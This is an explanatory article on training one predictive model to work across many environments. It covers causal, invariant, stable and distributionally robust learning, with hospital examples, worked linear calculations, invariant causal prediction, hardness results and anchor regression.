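# Training one model for many environments: causal, invariant, stable and distributionally robust learning

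## What does it mean for one model to work in many environments?

Developers usually fit a predictive model to data from a few places, years or populations, but people then use it in other settings, where the data may differ. Machine-learning researchers call this problem out-of-distribution generalisation, or domain generalisation when the training data come from several distinct sources. Most of the methods they have proposed aim for one model that performs acceptably wherever it is likely to be used. Causal, invariant, stable and distributionally robust learning are four families of such methods, and they differ mainly in what they assume can change between environments.

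It is well documented that models trained at one hospital can perform worse at another. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) took 28 routine measurements from intensive-care records in Boston and Dresden and trained six types of model on each hospital's data. One task was to predict whether a patient would stay a week or more, using data from the first 24 hours. They scored the models by AUROC, the percentage chance that a model ranks a random long-stay patient above a random short-stay one, so guessing scores 50 and a perfect model scores 100. The best Boston model, a set of boosted decision trees, scored 78.4 on new Boston patients and about 58 in Dresden. The other five Boston models also lost at least 15 points each. The models trained in Dresden lost between 0.8 and 8.9 points in Boston.

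Part of the drop reflects a harder task, since even the best model trained in Dresden scored only 73.7 there. The imported model still scored about 15 points lower.

To see what had gone wrong, Bohlen and colleagues compared the relations the models had learned for another task, predicting death in intensive care. Heart rate was related to risk in the same way at both sites, with the lowest risk around 70 to 80 beats per minute. But a low fraction of oxygen in the air a patient breathes went with a higher risk of death in the Boston models and a lower risk in the Dresden models. Dresden staff apparently record 21%, the figure for ordinary room air, when a patient is not on a ventilator, and the average was 31% in Dresden against 55% in Boston. The relation between albumin, a blood protein, and risk also reversed, although albumin values looked similar at the two hospitals.

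Drops of this kind are common, but their size varies. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found lower performance at outside sites in all six studies it covered. In one study, specificity (the share of unaffected patients whom the model correctly clears) fell from 94% to 70% on a group of older trauma patients. In another, accuracy fell by about one point.

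### The basic terms

An environment is a source of data with its own distribution: a hospital, a region, a year. Let X stand for the inputs, Y for the outcome, and L(f, e) for the expected loss of model f in environment e, meaning its average penalty for wrong predictions over cases from e. Pooled training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, fits one model to minimise the average loss over all the training data together. If the environments e₁, e₂ and so on contribute shares w₁, w₂ and so on of the data, pooled training minimises

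w₁ L(f, e₁) + w₂ L(f, e₂) + …

When a model is trained on pooled data, an environment that supplies little data has little influence on the result. If future data resemble the pooled past data, this procedure is sound and has a well-developed theory.

The joint distribution of inputs X and outcome Y is the product P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), so it can change in two ways. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, the new hospital has older patients, but a patient with given measurements faces the same risk as before. Under concept shift, P(Y | X) changes. The oxygen readings in Boston and Dresden show both shifts, and albumin comes close to showing only concept shift.

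Covariate shift is easier to handle than concept shift. A flexible model that has learned the correct P(Y | X) remains correct when the mix of patients changes. A simple model, though, may have fitted the common cases well and the rare ones poorly, and those rare cases may be common at the next hospital. Under concept shift, the same input requires different predictions at two hospitals, and a single model gives only one.

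A spurious feature is an input that helps predict Y in some environments but whose relation to Y varies between environments. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) repeats a well-known example, an image classifier that failed on cows at the beach because it relied on grass in the background. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues describe a medical example in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They trained a network on pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34% showed pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Its AUROC was 0.931 (out of 1) on new images from the two sites together, but 0.815 on images from a third site in Indiana.

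A second network, trained only to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of images from the two training sites. One clue was the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image. Ranking patients by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, scored 0.861. Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how unevenly the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases were at Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but the gap grew from almost zero to 0.26 as the hospital became more informative, which is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

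Two measures of failure recur throughout the literature. Excess loss is a model's expected loss in an environment minus the unavoidable loss from noise there. It separates a model that fits badly from a place where outcomes are hard to predict, which is the distinction that the Dresden scores called for. Worst-case loss is the largest expected loss over a stated set S of environments or distributions:

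maximum of L(f, e) over all e in S

Everything depends on S. A model with a small worst-case loss over two hospitals may have an enormous one over three.

### Two hospitals

In a small example, hospital A has 70% of the patients and hospital B has 30%. At both, two inputs X₁ and X₂ predict an outcome Y. The inputs are uncorrelated, with zero mean and unit variance, and the noise is equally large at both hospitals. The best coefficients are (1, 1) at A and (1, 0.2) at B, so X₂ matters much less at B. A third hospital, C, contributes no training data. Its best coefficients are (1, −1), so the relationship between X₂ and Y is reversed there, as it was for the oxygen reading in Dresden.

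The set-up is a special case of the linear model in *Heterogeneous Data Game* (Xu, Wang and Li, 2025), where differences in coefficients represent concept shift and differences in input covariances represent covariate shift. Here the inputs have the same distribution at all three hospitals, so the only shift is concept shift.

Take a model with coefficients (s, t) at a hospital whose best coefficients are (a, b). Its error on a patient is

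(a − s) X₁ + (b − t) X₂ + noise

When we square this and average over patients, the cross terms vanish because the inputs are uncorrelated with each other and with the noise. Each input has variance 1, so the result is (a − s)² + (b − t)² plus the variance of the noise. The excess loss is therefore the squared distance between the model's coefficients and the hospital's.

Pooled training has an easy choice for the first coefficient, since A and B agree on 1. For the second it minimises

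0.7 (t − 1)² + 0.3 (t − 0.2)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives t = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, the average of the two hospitals' coefficients weighted by each hospital's share of patients. The pooled model is (1, 0.76).

| Hospital | Share of training data | Best coefficients | Excess loss of the pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | (1, 1) | 0.24² = 0.058 |
| B | 30% | (1, 0.2) | 0.56² = 0.314 |
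| A and B, weighted by patients | 100% | – | 0.134 |
| C | none | (1, −1) | 1.76² = 3.10 |

B's excess loss is more than five times A's, purely because B has fewer patients. No single linear model can bring the average below 0.134; only separate models for A and B could, which matters once several firms compete for the hospitals' business. At C, the pooled model does worse than predicting the average outcome for every patient, which amounts to coefficients of (0, 0) and has an excess loss of 2.

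A single model can do better on real data. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* describes a model trained on pooled records from two Dutch hospitals. It matched each hospital's own model on that hospital's patients, which suggests that the two hospitals differed far less than A and B do. At a third hospital, Amsterdam University Medical Center, the pooled model scored 5.4 points below the local model. The two single-hospital models scored 6.0 and 6.8 points below it, so pooling may have helped a little, though the uncertainty on each figure is around two points.

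### Three targets

"Many environments" can mean the ones in the training data, in which case we already have all the relevant evidence. The pooled model's worst-case excess loss across A and B is 0.314, and anyone who finds that too high can ask for a different compromise between the two.

Working in many environments can also mean working on mixtures of them. Suppose that next year a fraction p of patients comes from A and the rest from B. The pooled model's excess loss on this mixture is 0.058p + 0.314(1 − p). This is a weighted average of its excess losses on A and B, so it never exceeds the larger of the two, and the worst mixture is B alone. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, state that for any model and any number of environments, the smallest achievable worst-case loss over all mixtures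 equals the smallest achievable worst-case loss over the training environments themselves. Guarding against every change in the proportions is therefore equivalent to guarding against each environment separately.

Many people who want a robust model have the more ambitious goal of making it work in environments that nobody has sampled. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) starts with rural clinics, which must rely on tools that data-rich hospitals built for their own patients. The paper mentions what the field calls the Harvard–Stanford problem, in which a predictor trained at one leading centre can do worse at the other than the predictor trained there. Retraining is an option for both centres but not for a clinic with no data.

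C is an environment of this sort. No mixture of A and B resembles it, because every such mixture has a best second coefficient between 0.2 and 1. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* widens the set of mixtures by allowing negative weights, but reaching C's coefficients would require weighting A by −1.5 and B by 2.5. The data from A and B give no reason to go that far, or in that direction.

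### Why an unseen environment requires an assumption

This result does not depend on the particular numbers. Suppose the unseen hospital's best coefficients could be either (1, m) or (1, −m). The training data from A and B are the same in both cases, so any training method must produce the same model. If that model's second coefficient is t, its excess loss is at least (t − m)² in one case and (t + m)² in the other. The larger of these is at least m², so the worst-case loss can be arbitrarily large unless m is bounded. More patients from A and B would not help, because the argument holds for any sample size.

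Dwork and colleagues point out that if all the observed populations are identical and the new one differs markedly from them, there is little reason to expect what was learned from them to apply to it. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) had already treated success as dependent on how similar the training and test distributions are, and asked which assumptions about that similarity learning needs.

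Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* that even a simple family of models does not guarantee success at a demanding version of the task. Their learner knows that the true rule belongs to a given list, sees noiseless labels for every input in a finite region, and must recover the rule exactly on all of the infinitely many inputs. However short the list (as long as it has more than two rules) and however large the region, the inputs can be divided into seen and unseen so that the learner fails for some rule. The paper also reports that tolerating errors does not by itself remove the difficulty.

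They also show that if the order in which regions become visible is fixed in advance and the list of rules is finite, some finite amount of observation is enough for every rule on the list. So any guarantee depends on both the class of models and how what the learner has seen relates to what it has not.

Something must therefore stay fixed across environments, and, separately, it must be possible to identify it from the training environments. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) points out that low error and invariance across the training environments are not enough; a relation that holds and predicts well in every environment must also exist, and one must assume enough to conclude that the relation found in training holds in the others. In the example, the first coefficient equals 1 at A and B, but its value of 1 at C is a stipulation that no analysis of A and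 B could have established.

Dwork and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee that doesn't assume a link between old sites and new ones. They discard every candidate model whose error exceeds a threshold at any observed site, then require the learned model to do only about as well at the new site as the worst remaining candidate. Their theorems concern yes-or-no predictions, but the idea also applies here. A threshold of 0.2 on excess loss excludes the pooled model, whose excess loss at B is 0.314. The remaining models have second coefficients of about 0.6, and the worst of them has an excess loss of 2.7 at C. The guarantee holds at C but is nearly useless, as it should be when A and B have so little to do with C.

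### Four families

The four families differ in what they allow to change between environments. Causal learning allows interventions, which are outside changes to how some variable arises, and assumes that the mechanism producing Y from its direct causes stays the same. Invariant learning uses data labelled by environment. It allows the relation between some features and Y to change across environments, and assumes that a relation that is stable across all the labelled environments will hold elsewhere. Stable learning usually works from a single dataset without environment labels and attributes change to selection. Different combinations of inputs get into the data in different places, so inputs that occur together in one sample may not do so in the next. Distributionally robust learning doesn't require an account of where the change comes from. The user specifies a set of distributions, called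 the ambiguity set, which often contains every distribution within a certain distance of the training data, and the method trains the model for the distribution in that set on which it would perform worst.

This grouping draws on *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, a 2021 survey by Liu, Shen and colleagues. Xu and colleagues list the same four approaches side by side. The survey's top-level division follows the stages of building a model, and it also covers approaches that belong to none of the four, such as training strategies for image classifiers.

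These approaches also overlap. Liu and colleagues show that in a linear causal model, if the ambiguity set contains every distribution that interventions on the inputs could produce, the distributionally robust solution is the causal coefficients. Any other choice has an infinite worst-case loss, for much the same reason that m² had no upper limit in the discussion above. Invariant learning grew out of a statistical test for causes. Under covariate shift, stable learning can be understood as a search for the smallest set of inputs that predicts Y as well as all of them do, which is closely related to a set that causal researchers look for.

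In practice, the families differ in the knowledge they require from the user: a causal account, trustworthy environment labels, a view about selection, or a sensible size for the ambiguity set. In *Data Heterogeneity Modeling for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Liu and Cui (2025) criticize many methods for assuming such properties of the data without checking them. They consider this the main reason theoretical robustness has so often failed to bring practical benefits.

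## Why might a model built on causes survive a change of environment?

Causal learning starts from the distinction between inputs that help produce an outcome and inputs that only accompany it. Suppose older patients stay longer in hospital because of their age, and staff order a nutrition review for patients who have already stayed a long time. Age and the review both predict length of stay. The effect of age on any one patient may well be the same at a hospital with older patients, but the review no longer helps predict length of stay if a hospital orders one for everybody on the first day. A model that uses only age is less accurate at the first hospital but safer to use elsewhere.

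### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model has one line for each variable, giving the variable as a function of its direct causes (its parents) and a noise term of its own. This small model comes from Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, with the letters changed:

W ← √0.5 · ε₁

Y ← W + √0.5 · ε₀

Z ← s · Y + ε₂

The three noise terms are independent and have variance 1. W, like age, is a cause of Y, and Z, like the nutrition review, is a consequence of Y. Each arrow means that the left side is produced from the right, so we can't move terms across it as we could in an equation.

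An intervention replaces one of these lines and leaves the others unchanged. It may set a variable to a fixed value, which researchers call a do-intervention, or change the variable's noise or its dependence on its parents. For example, a change in s is an intervention on Z. The assumption that one line can change without affecting the others is called modularity.

If environments differ only through interventions on W and Z, the equation for Y is the same in all of them. Given W = w, the outcome is w plus noise of variance 0.5, whatever has happened to the other variables. In general, the distribution of Y given its parents depends only on Y's own equation and the distribution of Y's noise, so it stays the same when interventions change neither. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, calls the proof trivial and traces the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943.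 The result requires the full set of parents, because a change in the distribution of an omitted parent can alter the relation between Y and the remaining inputs.

Ordinary training also uses inputs other than the parents if they reduce the error. With s = 1, the best linear predictor is ⅔W + ⅓Z, which has an expected squared error of 0.33, while W alone has 0.5. If s changes to −1, the error of the two-input model rises to 1.22, which is worse than the error of 1 from predicting the average for everybody. The error of the model that uses W alone stays at 0.5.

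To detect the problem, we need data from at least two environments between which the relation to Z changes. More data from one environment would not help. Fan and colleagues prove that any coefficients that give weight to an input outside the true set are the best predictor under some distribution consistent with the true relation.

### Invariant causal prediction

Developers rarely know the causal diagram. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, reversed the argument. If the true causes give an invariant relation, then sets of inputs with an invariant relation are candidates for the true causes. Their three-step method needs data labelled by environment, but not a record of which variables the interventions affected.

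1. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, test whether the relation between Y and that subset is the same in all environments. In a linear model, this means the same regression coefficients and the same distribution of residuals (the errors left over after the fit).
2. Keep each subset that the test does not reject at some level α, such as 5%.
3. Return only the inputs that appear in every subset kept.

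With probability at least 1 − α, every variable the method returns is a true direct cause. The set of true causes is invariant, so a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. Whenever the test accepts that set, the intersection of all accepted sets can contain only true causes. The guarantee depends on only this one test being right, so the method needs no correction for the huge number of subsets tested.

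In the first environment, the model above has s = 1 and W has variance 0.5. In the second, s = −1 and W has variance 1. With unlimited data, the tests give the following results.

| Inputs used | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | variance of Y is 1 | variance of Y is 1.5 | no |
| W | coefficient 1, residual variance 0.5 | coefficient 1, residual variance 0.5 | yes |
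| Z | coefficient 0.5 | coefficient −0.6 | no |
| W and Z | coefficients ⅔ and ⅓ | coefficients ⅔ and −⅓ | no |

Only {W} survives, and the method returns W.

The guarantee held in simulations. Peters and colleagues drew 100 random scenarios and generated 1,000 data sets from each. Their method made a false selection in no more than about 5% of data sets, as intended, while every rival method did so at least 40% of the time in some scenarios. However, their method did best at finding the complete set of causes in only 23 scenarios, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, a method that exploits non-normal noise.

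The method is similarly conservative on real data. One application used the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, measured in 160 samples of normal yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The method found eight significant cause-and-effect pairs, and according to Bühlmann, six of them were true strong effects when checked against deletions held out of the analysis. That accuracy is good, but eight pairs is very few for a network of that size.

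### Why the answer is often empty

If the variance of W in the example had stayed at 0.5 and only s had changed, the distribution of Y would be the same in both environments, so the empty set would pass the test. The method intersects all the sets that pass, so it would return the empty set even though {W} also passes. Interventions on the consequences of Y can rule those variables out as causes, but they can't establish that anything else is a cause.

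The same thing happens when the environments do differ in the right way but the sample is too small for the test to detect the difference. It can also happen when two inputs are near-duplicates, such as two blood-pressure readings taken a minute apart. A subset with the first reading and another with the second may both pass, and if the two subsets have no inputs in common, their intersection is empty.

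The method also returns an empty answer in the opposite case, where every subset fails because the environments alter Y's own mechanism. Anyone who gets an empty result should therefore check which subsets passed before interpreting it.

Peters and colleagues give conditions under which the method recovers all the causes, given enough data. One is that each input has its own intervention, which shifts its mean or changes its noise. Another is that the noise of all the inputs changes at once in a single new environment. For some causal diagrams, one intervention on one well-placed parent is nearly always enough. Weaker conditions may also be enough, but Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) say in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that the method easily ends up returning no causes when there are too few interventions.

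### The two hospitals

The best coefficients on inputs X₁ and X₂ are (1, 1) at hospital A and (1, 0.2) at hospital B, and the inputs are uncorrelated. A lenient test of invariance compares only the regression coefficients at the two hospitals. Any set of inputs containing X₂ fails, because the coefficient on X₂ is 1 at A and 0.2 at B. X₁ alone passes, with a coefficient of 1 at both, and the empty set passes because it has no coefficients to compare. The most predictive invariant model is therefore (1, 0).

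| Model | Excess loss at A | At B | At C | Average over patients of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, (1, 0.76) | 0.058 | 0.314 | 3.10 | 0.134 |
| Invariant, (1, 0) | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.712 |

Dropping X₂ cuts the loss at C by two thirds, but it makes the average loss at the hospitals that supplied the data about five times as large. Nearly all of that increase comes from A.

The stricter test rejects (1, 0). This model omits X₂, so its residual at a hospital with second coefficient b is bX₂ plus noise, which has variance b² plus the noise variance. b² is 1 at A and 0.04 at B. Invariant causal prediction compares residuals as well as coefficients, so with enough data it would reject all four subsets and return nothing. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) also requires both the coefficients and the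 expected squared error to match, so its rule rejects (1, 0) for the same reason.

The appropriate test depends on what we think happened. If X₂ is a direct cause of Y and its effect differs between hospitals, then Y's mechanism has changed. The causal argument rules out such a change, so the strict test's rejection is correct. If a user expects the coefficients to be stable but not the residuals, Bühlmann suggests testing only the coefficients. This gives a usable model, though calling it "causal" would claim too much.

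The lenient result also depends on the correlation between X₁ and X₂. If that correlation were 0.5 at both hospitals, X₁ used alone would partly reflect the effect of X₂, and its coefficient would be 1.5 at A and 1.1 at B. No model except the empty one would then pass even the lenient test.

### When is the causal model the best worst-case choice?

Suppose the second coefficient b of a new hospital may lie anywhere between −M and M, while the first is always 1. A model (1, c) has excess loss (b − c)². The worst hospital for it is at the end of the range on the other side of zero from c, at a distance of |c| + M. Its worst-case excess loss is therefore

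(|c| + M)²

which is smallest at c = 0, where it equals M². With M = 1 the range covers A, B and C. The invariant model's worst case is 1, and the pooled model's is 3.10.

Fan and colleagues prove a general version. They consider every distribution in which the expected value of Y given its true causes follows the true coefficients, and in which σ² limits both the size of the inputs and the variance of Y given its causes. Over this set, the causal coefficients have a worst-case loss of σ². Any other coefficients have a worst-case loss that is higher by at least σ² times their squared distance from the causal ones.

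Both results rely on the adversary being able to reverse the unstable relation. If the setup is otherwise the same but we know that b lies between 0.2 and 1, the best choice is the midpoint, c = 0.6. Its worst-case excess loss is 0.16, compared with 1 for the invariant model.

Y's mechanism varies between the hospitals, so they may not be a fair test of the causal argument. But the same thing happens in the model with W and Z, where Y's mechanism is fixed. If s always lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the predictor ⅔W + ⅓Z has an error between 0.25 and 0.47, which is lower in every environment than the causal predictor's constant error of 0.5.

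Some writers state the causal case without any such condition. In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) presents as a theorem that any predictor using spurious features has a higher worst-case loss than the causal one. In the proof, Fokoué notes that the relation between the spurious feature and Y must change in some environment. That is true, but the change may be too small to cancel what the feature contributes, as it is when s stays between 0.5 and 1.5.

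Gu and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff with pictures of cows and camels. Suppose 95% of the animals stand on their usual background (grass for cows, sand for camels) in one training environment and 70% in another. An invariant model ignores the background. That is the best policy if every animal in the next environment is on the wrong background, but it discards useful information wherever more than half are on the usual one. Whether the causal model's protection against a reversal is worth the lost information depends on how likely a reversal is. The next section covers methods that use regularisation to provide part of this protection.

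### Environment invariant least squares

Invariant causal prediction returns only the inputs it can identify as causes with statistical confidence, and there may be none. Fan and colleagues wanted a method that always returns a predictor, so they proposed environment invariant linear least squares, which minimises the pooled loss plus γ times a penalty. For each input that the model uses, the method averages the product of that input and the model's residual within each environment. The penalty is the sum of the squares of these averages, weighted by environment.

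The penalty is zero when the residuals are uncorrelated with every input the model uses, in every environment. Equivalently, adjusting the coefficients on those inputs would not improve the model in any environment. Inputs that the model leaves out incur no penalty, so dropping an unstable input can avoid it. A model that uses no inputs also has zero penalty, but the pooled loss rules it out.

In the hospital example, we weight each hospital by its number of patients. For a model (1, c) with c different from zero, X₁ contributes no penalty, and the contribution of X₂ happens to equal the model's average excess loss. The pooled model is therefore still the best of these, with a total of 0.134(1 + γ). The model (1, 0), which drops X₂, has no penalty and a total of 0.712, so the method keeps the pooled model until γ reaches about 4.3 and then switches to (1, 0).

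A large γ leads to the true coefficients only if the environments differ enough. An input is spurious here if, in the data pooled over environments, it is correlated with the noise in Y that the true causes leave unexplained. The identification condition requires every set of inputs that contains a spurious one to have different best coefficients in at least two environments. A and B satisfy it, because the best coefficients for every set that includes X₂ differ between them. Two environments can be enough, however many inputs there are.

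The condition can fail even when the environments are very different. In the model with W and Z, suppose s is ½ in one environment and 2 in the other. The best coefficient for predicting Y from Z alone is s/(s² + 1), which is 0.4 in both, so {Z} looks as invariant as {W} if we compare only coefficients. The residual variances, however, are 0.8 and 0.2. The stricter test from Zhang and colleagues, which requires equal errors, would therefore correctly reject {Z}, although it left us with no model for the hospitals.

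γ must be larger when the spurious relation is stronger relative to how much it varies between environments. In another cows-and-camels example, Fan and colleagues expect a moderate γ to be enough if the usual background appears 90% of the time in one environment and 60% in the other. If the rates are 90% and 89%, γ must be much larger, and the method needs much more data.

### Finding an invariant model can be computationally hard

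Invariant causal prediction searches over subsets of the inputs, and p inputs have 2ᵖ subsets. The 28 measurements in the Boston and Dresden study would give about 268 million. *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (2025) measured the method's running time on random causal diagrams with 3 to 20 variables and found that it grew exponentially.

Gu and colleagues studied the problem of deciding whether some non-empty set of inputs has the same, non-zero best coefficients in two environments. They proved that this is NP-hard, even when we know the exact covariances among the inputs, and between the inputs and Y, in each environment. A fast algorithm that worked in every case would therefore also give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which would mean that P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, although nobody has proved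 it.

The proof translates 3SAT, a problem known to be hard, into a question about invariant sets. A 3SAT formula consists of k clauses, such as "v₁ or v₂ or not v₃", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. A clause with three variables has eight combinations of values, and seven of them satisfy it. Gu and colleagues create one input for each satisfying combination of each clause, plus one extra, for a total of 7k + 1 inputs.

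In the first environment the inputs are uncorrelated and each has a covariance of 1 with Y, so the best coefficients for any subset are all 1. An invariant subset must therefore have coefficients of 1 in the second environment too, where the covariances depend on which inputs conflict. Two inputs conflict if they belong to the same clause or give the same variable opposite values. Gu and colleagues choose the numbers so that the coefficients all equal 1 only if the subset contains the extra input and exactly k others, no two of which conflict. Those k inputs give one satisfying combination for each clause, and because the combinations are consistent with one another, together they solve the formula. So an invariant subset exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

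Each solution to the formula corresponds to exactly one invariant set, so Gu and colleagues can show that the problem stays hard even when at most one invariant set exists. Accepting a roughly correct answer doesn't help much, because coefficients within a certain distance of an invariant solution are enough to recover the formula's solution. Data from more patients wouldn't help either, since the problem already includes the exact covariances.

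However, this is a worst-case result. It shows that no fast algorithm works on some pairs of environments, which encode logic puzzles, but it doesn't show that hospital data resemble those pairs. Gu and colleagues also describe an easy case. If the true causes are uncorrelated with one another in every environment, and the identification condition holds, we can check the inputs one at a time and discard those whose individual coefficients vary. The two hospitals are an example of this case.

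Researchers also reduce the number of subsets they test. For the yeast data, Peters and colleagues first picked ten candidate causes for each gene and then considered subsets of at most three, leaving 176 to test. This is safe only if the first step keeps the true causes. Zhang and colleagues use mixed-integer programming, which can rule out whole groups of subsets without testing each one and gives a bound on how far its current answer could be from the best. It may still take exponential time on hard problems, but the user can see whether the search has finished.

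Adding inputs one at a time, keeping each only if it makes the relation more stable, is riskier because the search can reject a true cause at its first step. In a simulation in *sHAIL-Causal* (2026), a model with only one of the two true causes was slightly less invariant than a model with no inputs (0.1663 against 0.1617, where lower is better).

### When the causal argument fails

Hidden confounding breaks the link between causes and stable regressions. Suppose an unrecorded variable H, such as frailty, affects both an input X and the outcome:

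X ← H + η

Y ← X + H + noise

The causal coefficient of X is 1. If H and η both have variance 1, a regression of Y on X gives 1.5, because X also carries information about H. If the variance of η is 3 in another environment, the regression gives 1.25. The regression coefficient changes even though X is a cause of Y and the mechanism of Y stays the same.

Invariant causal prediction's guarantee weakens only somewhat here. Under a further technical assumption (that independences in the data come from the causal diagram and not from coincidence), the variables it returns will all still be direct or indirect causes of Y with probability at least 1 − α. Peters and colleagues also propose a different test, which looks for coefficients that make the residual's distribution the same in every environment but doesn't require the residual to be independent of the inputs. In this example a coefficient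 of 1 passes, since Y − X is H plus noise. However, ordinary regression can no longer find the coefficients, and a brute-force search soon takes a lot of computation.

Even the correct causal coefficient may be a poor choice for prediction when there is confounding. If the variance of η could be arbitrarily large, only the causal coefficient, 1, would keep the loss bounded. But if the variance never exceeds 3, then, leaving out the noise in Y, a coefficient of 1.25 has a worst-case loss of 0.75, compared with 1 for the causal coefficient.

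Interventions on Y are a more basic problem. A new treatment may change survival among patients with the same recorded condition, and then the relation between the true causes and the outcome is no longer invariant. If this change occurs among the training environments, a strict test will eventually reject every subset. When only a few environments are affected, Peters and colleagues suggest keeping a subset if it is invariant after leaving out some small number of them. If the change first occurs at the new hospital, no test on the training data can detect it.

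When interventions are too few or too weak, invariant causal prediction tends to return nothing. Methods that always produce a model, including environment invariant least squares, may return one with spurious inputs, and Zhang and colleagues point out that these methods then don't guarantee recovering even some of the true causes. This is arguably worse for a user than getting nothing, since the output looks the same whether or not it includes spurious inputs.

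Collecting more environments may not help if the spurious relations barely differ between them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this difference in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* If there is no difference, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the stable features. In one setting they analyse, the number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so halving the difference requires about four times as much data. A few hospitals with very different practices can therefore be more informative than many similar ones.

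## How can a model trade causal protection against accuracy?

A fully invariant model ignores every input whose relation to the outcome varies, however useful that input usually is. In the cows-and-camels example from Gu and colleagues, it ignores the background because the animals appear on their usual background 95% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other. With enough data, it would also ignore the background if the rates were 95% and 94%, which would make it less accurate in any environment that resembles the training data.

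A less drastic option is to keep the background but give it less weight than pooled training would. In Bühlmann's version of the worst-case argument for causal models, the inputs can change by any amount. If we limit the change, the best model usually lies between the pooled one and the causal one, and the user can adjust the limit. Anchor regression, DRIG and invariance-guided regularisation all work roughly like this, but they differ in the evidence used to decide what needs protection.

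### Anchor regression

An anchor is a variable that influences the data and that nothing else in the model influences, such as the date or the hospital. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, use it only during training. They split each of the model's residuals into a part that the anchor predicts and a remainder. If the anchor is an environment label, the predicted part is just the average residual in that environment. The method then minimises

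(mean squared remainder) + γ × (mean squared predicted part)

With γ = 1, the two parts add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is the pooled model. With γ = 0, the loss excludes any error that a whole environment shares. As γ grows towards infinity, the penalty forces the average residual to zero in every environment, if any model can achieve that. Economists call this limit instrumental-variables regression. It gives the causal coefficients if the anchors affect Y only through the inputs, are unrelated to any hidden causes, and vary the inputs enough.

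An example from the paper shows what happens in between. The anchor A is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and H is a hidden variable:

X ← A + H + ε₁

Y ← X + 2H + ε₂

H and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1. A model that predicts bX has the residual (1 − b)A + (3 − b)H + (1 − b)ε₁ + ε₂, and only the first term depends on the anchor. The objective is therefore

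(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + γ(1 − b)²

Suppose a new environment replaces A with a fixed shift t. The expected squared error there is the same expression with t² in place of γ. Minimising the objective therefore minimises the worst-case loss over all shifts with t² no larger than γ. The solution is b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ).

| γ | Coefficient b | Error with no shift | Error at t = 1.8 | Error at t = 4 |
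|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 19.0 |
| 1 (pooled) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 5.33 |
| infinite (causal) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The model with γ = 5 guards against shifts of up to √5 (about 2.2). It does best of the four at a shift of 1.8, and the causal model does better than it only when the shift exceeds about 3.5.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the objective equals a worst-case loss in any linear causal model of this kind, including models with several inputs and hidden variables. The guarantee covers only shifts in the directions in which the anchors moved the variables during training, up to √γ times as strong as the training shifts. But these shifts may act on Y itself or on hidden variables, which the usual argument for causal models excludes. In one of the paper's examples, the shift acts on the hidden variable, and the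 causal coefficient does worse than the pooled one at every size of shift.

The gains on real data were modest. Rothenhäusler and colleagues predicted 17,379 hourly bike rental counts in Washington, D.C., from the weather, with the day as the anchor. They computed each model's average error on each held-out day. A γ of about 2 gave the lowest 90th percentile of these daily errors, about 10% lower than with ordinary least squares. They chose that γ on the same held-out days, so 10% is probably a little optimistic.

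For the two hospitals, anchor regression returns the pooled model, (1, 0.76), whatever γ is. Every variable has a mean of zero at both hospitals, so any linear model has an average residual of zero at each, and the penalty vanishes. Rothenhäusler and colleagues had the same problem when they looked for relations between genes that hold across 13 human tissues. Expression levels in their data had already been normalised within each tissue, so the tissue means were all zero and they could not use tissue, the obvious choice, as an anchor. They used other recorded sources of variation instead.

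### Using changes in variance

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, proposed a method that also learns from changes in variance. They call it DRIG, for "distributional robustness via invariant gradients". It minimises

(smallest loss) + γ × weighted average of (loss in each environment − smallest loss)

where the smallest loss is the model's loss in the environment where it does best. With γ = 0 only that environment counts, and γ = 1 gives pooled training. Larger values penalise gaps between environments. The penalty uses the whole loss, so it can detect a difference between environments even when all the means agree.

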